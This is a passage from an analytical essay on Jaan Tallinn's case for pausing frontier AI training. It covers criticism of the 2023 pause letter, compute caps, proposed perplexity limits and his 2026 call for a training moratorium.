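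He also weakened his own case for safety research. In 2024 he told Manifold that it is "a double-edged sword", because developers use almost every advance in it to make models more capable. Somebody who understands a model better can also train the next one more cheaply. If so, a pause spent on interpretability research might give the labs safer methods but also help them progress faster once it ended. By then he was shifting his support from research to legislation and built-in constraints on AI systems.

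Labenz also raised the version of the objection he found hardest to argue with, asking why anyone should pause if nobody can describe a path to safety. Tallinn had no path to offer. "Sorry, humanity. You have cancer," he said. He said the prognosis was bad but not hopeless, and that the future would be amazing for those who survived. His answer is honest and gives a reason to delay, but it doesn't establish how long the delay should be.

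### Could a pause do harm?

Ng thought a pause would be harmful because millions of people were already getting value from ChatGPT, and a model better than GPT-4 would improve the tools that others were building for education and health care. LeCun cited the Ottoman Empire, which he said had kept out the printing press for fear of losing religious and political control and had become an intellectual backwater.

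Tallinn replied that people could have much of this value without another big training run. Finished models cost little to run, and he expected a pause to push companies to get more out of the ones they already had. He told Labenz that systems at GPT-4's level would keep improving and could be "super disruptive" by themselves, though he was not confident that they would transform the economy. By this reasoning, a six-month pause would lose little. A pause without an end date could lose more, since the largest benefits that enthusiasts hope for, such as cures for most diseases, may need better models than those of 2023. Tallinn's answer is that a surviving civilisation can collect these benefits later, but that does not help people who would die before then.

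Another possible harm is hardware overhang. If chip factories keep working during a pause, computing power builds up, and when training resumes the labs could make a sudden jump instead of several smaller steps. London Futurists' notes list "the hardware overhang complication" among the things Tallinn discussed. If compute grows tenfold every 6 to 18 months, the range Tallinn gave, six months of growth multiplies it by between about 2 and 10. That is an upper limit, because part of the growth comes from rising spending, which a pause might discourage. At the high end, researchers would lose the chance to study a whole generation of models before the next arrived. A legal limit on training compute could prevent the jump if it stayed in force after the pause.

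Tallinn was most troubled by Anthropic's objection that safety researchers need frontier models to study, which he called a genuine dilemma. Anthropic co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei had made this case on FLI's podcast in 2022. Tallinn told Labenz that the question is how many generations a lab can keep doing this when each training run is largely uncontrolled and somebody might leak the result. He said that not enough thought had gone into it.

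He leaned towards the approach of Conjecture, which combined less capable language models into a more predictable structure instead of training the newest kind. He had invested in both Conjecture and Anthropic, so he had no obvious financial reason to prefer one. Anthropic's objection is weaker against a six-month pause than he allowed. The signatories asked labs not to go beyond GPT-4, so Anthropic could still have trained and studied a model as powerful as GPT-4. The objection becomes serious with a longer pause, if the dangerous abilities that researchers most need to understand appear only in models that nobody may train.

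### Too much alarm, or too little?

Some of the angriest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on large language models. On 31 March 2023, they replied in the DAIR institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it. They listed worker exploitation, mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, they agreed with some of the letter's measures but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*,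 Mitchell said that the letter's priorities benefited FLI's supporters and that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

Tallinn did not address this criticism in his April interview, but FLI did in its FAQs. The institute said it was deeply concerned about present harms, had supported laws against them, and did not see the two sets of problems as mutually exclusive. On hype, it admitted that it might be wrong about how soon human-level AI would arrive, but said the implications would be profound if it was right. Several of the letter's other requests, such as auditing, watermarks and legal liability, would help with the harms the four researchers named, but the pause itself would not, because it left every existing system on the market.

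Tallinn's later remarks come close to accepting that his priorities differ from those of these critics. AI safety campaigners have long debated whether to promote related issues, such as job losses, that the public grasps more easily. In 2026 he told Manifold that he sided with those who say "what you're actually worried about". He admitted that the other problems are real and need attention, but did not believe that solving them would prevent extinction.

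Yudkowsky, by contrast, declined to sign and argued in Time magazine that the letter asked for too little. He wanted the ban on large training runs to be worldwide and have no end date. Tallinn largely shared this goal and also wanted more than six months, but he wanted to ask for a short pause first because he thought the labs would find that harder to refuse than an indefinite one. Three years later, an interviewer asked him about the international treaty that Yudkowsky's institute was promoting. Tallinn said the main thing missing was for other countries to realise how much trouble the race had put them in, and that treaties would be easier to make once they did.

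## What came of the letter, and what does Tallinn ask for now?

None of the leading labs paused. Sam Altman said at an MIT event in April 2023 that the letter missed most of the technical nuance about where to pause, though he agreed that labs needed to take more care as models improved. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the New York Times podcast Hard Fork that he saw no effective way to pause without involving governments. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Semafor that the company has a policy of not signing petitions, although the company called it helpful that people were starting to debate AI safety.

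Altman had a point about the undefined threshold, but his own company was better placed than anyone to propose a precise one. Pichai's answer was close to Tallinn's existing view that governments were needed.

### The failure of Plan A

Tallinn was disappointed that the labs he had funded did not sign. In an interview that Semafor published on 28 April 2023, he said that "Plan A failed", referring to his strategy of steering AI companies towards safety by investing in them, not to the letter. He had put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups in that hope. The letter gave him a way to test the strategy, because the labs he had backed should have been among the easiest to persuade if his money had bought much influence.

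His verdict may be a little harsh. He told Semafor that Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but had waited to deal with safety concerns. But he did not say his investment had anything to do with this, and holding back a finished model does not reduce the danger he sees in training it. He called Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, then said he was "not sure if anyone should be" doing its dangerous work. By then he thought the best thing governments could do was cap the compute that anyone may use to train a new model.

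### Did the letter open the debate?

Six months after the letter, Tegmark told Albergotti that its success in starting a public conversation had overwhelmed him. He pointed to hearings in the US Senate, politicians who suddenly felt comfortable asking about the danger, and a recent poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause.

Supporters can also point to the statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Tallinn signed it. So did Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of the three labs whose training he had wanted to stop, and Hinton, who had objected to the pause. Tallinn had complained in April that people in the labs worried in private but avoided taking any steps in public. By signing, their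 leaders made their concern public, but the statement did not commit them to any action.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 could have caused much of this without the letter. ChatGPT had introduced millions of people to language models from November 2022, and GPT-4 followed shortly before the letter. Tegmark himself began his account with GPT-4, which he said had arrived sooner than most experts expected and left people with a lot of pent-up anxiety. Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023, but senators would probably have wanted to question the head of the company that made ChatGPT even without the letter.

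The September poll cannot separate these causes because it does not show what people thought in March. It would help to have a survey that asked the same question in February, in the two weeks between GPT-4 and the letter, and again in April. Senate records might show when staff began planning the hearings and whether they had the letter in mind. The people who signed in May but not in March could also say what, if anything, changed. Without such evidence, it seems most likely that the letter sped up a debate that was coming anyway and gave it a specific proposal to argue about, which is partly why pollsters could ask people about a pause.

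### A cap on compute

The compute cap went further than the letter's main request, because it would be a law from the start and would not expire after six months. Semafor's report gives no figure for the cap. In 2024, Tallinn sketched a way to enforce such a limit, using certified data centres and chips that need signed codes.

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would have stopped anyone from training GPT-4 again by the original method. That is the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would have allowed a run about five times as large as GPT-4's.

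In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that most of the Claude models it had released that year had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them far less. He included models that had pushed the frontier of capabilities, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's disclosures. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the count covers the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter there adds that the largest Claude models could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

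Even with that exception, McCandlish's statement weakens the case for a fixed cap. A limit of 10^26 FLOP, which would have looked strict in 2023, would have let Anthropic train most of its 2026 models. Tegmark anticipated this in 2023, when he told Albergotti that developers were using far more hardware than necessary to make up for "incredibly lousy software" and would eventually get the same abilities from much less.

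It is also a problem for Tallinn's estimate of a 1 to 50% risk of catastrophe for every tenfold increase in compute. Going from GPT-4 to a model just under 10^26 FLOP is a fivefold increase at most, or about 0.7 of a tenfold step. At his midpoint of 7% per step, the added risk would be 1 − 0.93^0.7, or about 5%. Yet since 2023, AI has started to cross the threshold that worried him most that year. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as having begun to automate more of their own development. If that is the main danger, most of the increase in risk came from something that the amount of compute does not measure.

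His forecast of the pace also looks too fast. He expected each tenfold increase to take 6 to 18 months. Even at 18 months each, there would have been two and a half such increases in the roughly 45 months between GPT-4's release and McCandlish's statement, taking the largest runs to about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. That is about 60 times the ceiling McCandlish gave for most of the year's Claude models, though Anthropic's largest runs, or another lab's, may have come closer to that figure.

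One repair is to count effective compute, which means multiplying the FLOP by how much more efficient training methods have become since some starting date. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who thinks that efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Tallinn's estimate makes more sense in terms of effective compute, but a fixed cap then looks weaker. If methods become three times as efficient every year, a lab that stays exactly at the cap still increases its effective compute tenfold about every 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3), and takes on Tallinn's risk each time. To hold the risk down, governments would have to keep lowering the cap.

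They would also need to look beyond training. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assume that developers get more capable models by scaling up pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. By then, companies were turning to models that improve their answers by reasoning for longer when someone uses them, and a cap on training compute does not count the compute used for that reasoning.

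backslashN worries about enforcement, because plans for international agreements tend to assume that governments can find every cluster of chips large enough to be dangerous. The worry seems premature for runs near 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that speed, 10^26 operations would keep about 29,000 of these chips busy for 100 days, which is hard to hide. A run of 10^25 needs only 2,900. Costs have also fallen within reach of more organisations. Tallinn spoke in 2023 of experiments costing several hundred million dollars, but Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Willison (2025) quotes, that Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it did not count as a 10^26 FLOP model, had cost a few tens of millions to train.

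So compute still tells an inspector roughly where to look. It says much less about how dangerous the resulting model will be.

### The labs propose their own limits

By late 2026 the labs that had ignored the letter were discussing how to slow down. Dario Amodei had called for them to coordinate on the pace of development. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers track their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining.

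A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and a perplexity of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measures the loss on its own unpublished code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Those losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

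Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. His proposal adds a measurable threshold, which the 2023 letter lacked, and a condition that would be enough to end a pause, which Tallinn did not name when he defended the letter.

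Loss per token is also hard to compare between labs, because Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose one model gives a whole word a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 1.39. Another splits the same word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. The two models predict the word equally well, but the second has a loss of 0.69 per token and so looks much closer to the limit. Labs could correct for this by measuring loss per character on the same text.

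A more serious problem is that pretraining is only one stage. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published his company's loss curve in reply and welcomed shared measures. But he warned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good results. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan argues that if labs capped loss alone, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous path.

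In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think other ways of slowing down would work better, but they support the limit as long as a reasonable third party judges whether labs keep to it. Otherwise, in their deliberately silly example, a lab could cheat by building a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z, since its perplexity would be infinite. They also suspect that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If so, a limit on the next pretraining run would come too late to prevent what Tallinn fears.

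OpenAI also seems to have done, briefly and alone, something like what the signatories had asked for. According to The Rupture Brief, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". They named no outside verifier, and the signatories had wanted a verifiable pause that covered every key actor. Still, the pause counts against the strongest version of the claim that competition makes stopping impossible, because it suggests that a leading lab can stop for a while. OpenAI has not shown that it would stay stopped if its rivals kept going.

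### A moratorium on training

Tallinn's latest request is for a moratorium on AI training, with no threshold. He made it in an interview for the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*, which the broadcaster reported on 5 December 2026, and said people could keep using current models in the meantime. According to Dina, he said he expected "extinction in the next few years" if humans do not keep AI under control. He did not think any government had realised what was coming.

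His reason was that AI now helps to build more AI, so its capabilities grow exponentially. In 2023 he had described this as a threshold not yet reached. The new request is also broader than the letter's, which covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. He told the BBC that current models could remain in use while people prepared to take the next steps more cautiously, according to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Anthropic investor warns AI could cause human extinction within years* (2026) describes the halt he wants as temporary. Neither report gives the halt's length or a condition for ending it.

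A complete halt would avoid much of the trouble with FLOP and perplexity limits, since nobody would have to decide which models are too powerful to train. Inspectors would still have to tell training apart from ordinary use. A halt would also share a problem that Larsen and colleagues raise about perplexity limits. Researchers could keep finding better training methods during the halt, and whoever resumed training first, or stole the methods, could then advance very quickly. The halt would need to cover some research as well, or last until people knew how to manage such rapid progress.

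Tallinn called the Trump administration's decision to block the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models a step in the right direction. The decision shows that a government friendly to the industry will overrule a leading lab, but it is an odd example for him to choose because the model had already been trained, and he has argued since 2023 that the danger begins in training.

The BBC also reported objections that warnings and calls for rules from inside the industry are hype for its products, and that they protect the largest developers from competition. The first objection fits Tallinn poorly, because he was repeating Yudkowsky's arguments more than a decade before he invested in Anthropic, and he wants to stop the company from training its next product. The second is stronger against this proposal. If all training stopped while existing models stayed on sale, the companies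 with the best models would keep their customers and nobody could catch up.

It is hard to say whether Tallinn would gain from a halt. Daily Baltic calls him a major investor in Anthropic but does not give the size of his stake. The company went public on 19 November 2026, and a halt might protect its current sales while destroying the growth that its new shareholders are paying for.
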